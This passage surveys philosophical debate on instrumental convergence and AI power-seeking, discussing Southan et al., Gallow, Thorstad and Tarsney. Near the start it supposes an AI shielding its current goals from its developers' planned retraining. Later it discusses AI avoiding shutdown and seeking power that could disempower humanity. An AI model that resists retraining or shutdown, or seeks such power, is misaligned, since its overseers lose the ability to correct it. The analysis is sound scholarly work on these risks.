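Keeping options open can conflict with protecting one's present goals when an agent can't stop those goals from changing. Suppose an AI has $1,000 and expects its developers to retrain it next month. It can spend the money on its present goal now, or put it in a trust that will spend it on that goal later. Either choice protects the goal but prevents its later self from using the money. It can also keep the money for whatever it wants after retraining. Parfit's young Russian faced the same choice, and gave up control of his land to protect his ideals.

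In an example from Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, an AI has the opposite priority. It rewrites its goals to win another agent's trust because it expects this to serve its present goals better than keeping them would. So an agent might give up options to preserve its goals, or change its goals so that it can secure more outcomes. The list of common intermediate goals doesn't determine which it will do.

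Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. But they distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends well, and argue that someone who drops a goal doesn't fail to take suitable means, because she hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal when she drops it and no longer has it afterwards.

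This argument resembles an established view of practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on this view, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Critics object that changing the belief seems less rational than the other two.

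A critic of Southan and colleagues discusses Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal before she finishes. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means of getting one. Southan and colleagues reply that the ordinary rule that we should take the necessary means to our goals doesn't apply when the means is keeping the goal itself.

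The critic's argument is more convincing for the agents in Turner's and Tarsney's models, which judge the whole future by what they want now. If Marian is such an agent, and she values a blue wall at 10 and pressing the button at −1, she will press it. In reply to similar criticism, Southan says he and his co-authors claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, and don't predict what agents will do. If they are right, a person who wants to save may pay for a locked account, but it wouldn't be irrational for her to let the wish to save fade instead.

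### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list, but he finds that agents with randomly drawn desires tend to choose options that leave them more choices later. In one of his games, an agent called Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will pass up the first.

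Whether Sia can bind herself makes no difference in this game. If she can, or if she is resolute enough not to need to, she picks the best complete plan on the first day, and four of the five plans begin with waiting. If she binds herself that day to take the fourth prize, she still has several days of formal choices ahead, but the outcome is already settled. She can therefore pass through many choices without keeping her options open.

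The tendency also doesn't guarantee that Sia will survive to make those choices. Gallow describes a game in which she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. Five of her six possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably risk her life in the first round.

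Gallow also cautions that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but will probably pick neither.

### How much an agent will pay to keep options open

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth what the agent would have to give up to get it. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

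Thorstad therefore separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the main arguments for expecting AI to seek power need the strongest claim but mostly support the weakest.

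How much an agent will give up for more options depends on its goals. Suppose it can keep its present position or gamble on a more powerful one, and losing the gamble is worth 0. If it values its present position at 0.6 and the more powerful one at 0.9, it will accept any risk of losing below one in three, since (1 − 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.6. If it is easily satisfied and values the two positions at 0.95 and 0.98, it will accept a risk of only about 3%. An agent that likes having options may also give one up for a small expected gain, as a saver does when she locks her money away.

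Thorstad also objects directly to counting possible end states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is best for most rewards. Entering is a commitment that gives up every option outside Dreamland, yet by this count it keeps more options open than staying out.

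This trick would either give designers a simple way to make AI safe or fail because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second view. But if an agent can treat a thousand kinds of sheep-counting as one option, the number of states is a poor guide to whether it will avoid being switched off.

He raises a similar doubt about rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would be a criminal, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. An AI's values will similarly come from its training, which need not make every rearrangement equally likely.

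That is a good reason not to read the theorems as probabilities, although it doesn't show that training will produce safe values. Tarsney leaves open how closely real AI systems will resemble agents with randomly drawn goals. But he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

He thinks the claim will be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent that already had such power would gain little from threats or promises, because nobody else could do much to help or stop it. It would still have a use for commitment devices if it expected its own goals to change. When many agents have similar power, seeking power is riskier and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet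 life. Each agent also has more to gain from making its promises credible, and giving up an option may be the only way to do that.
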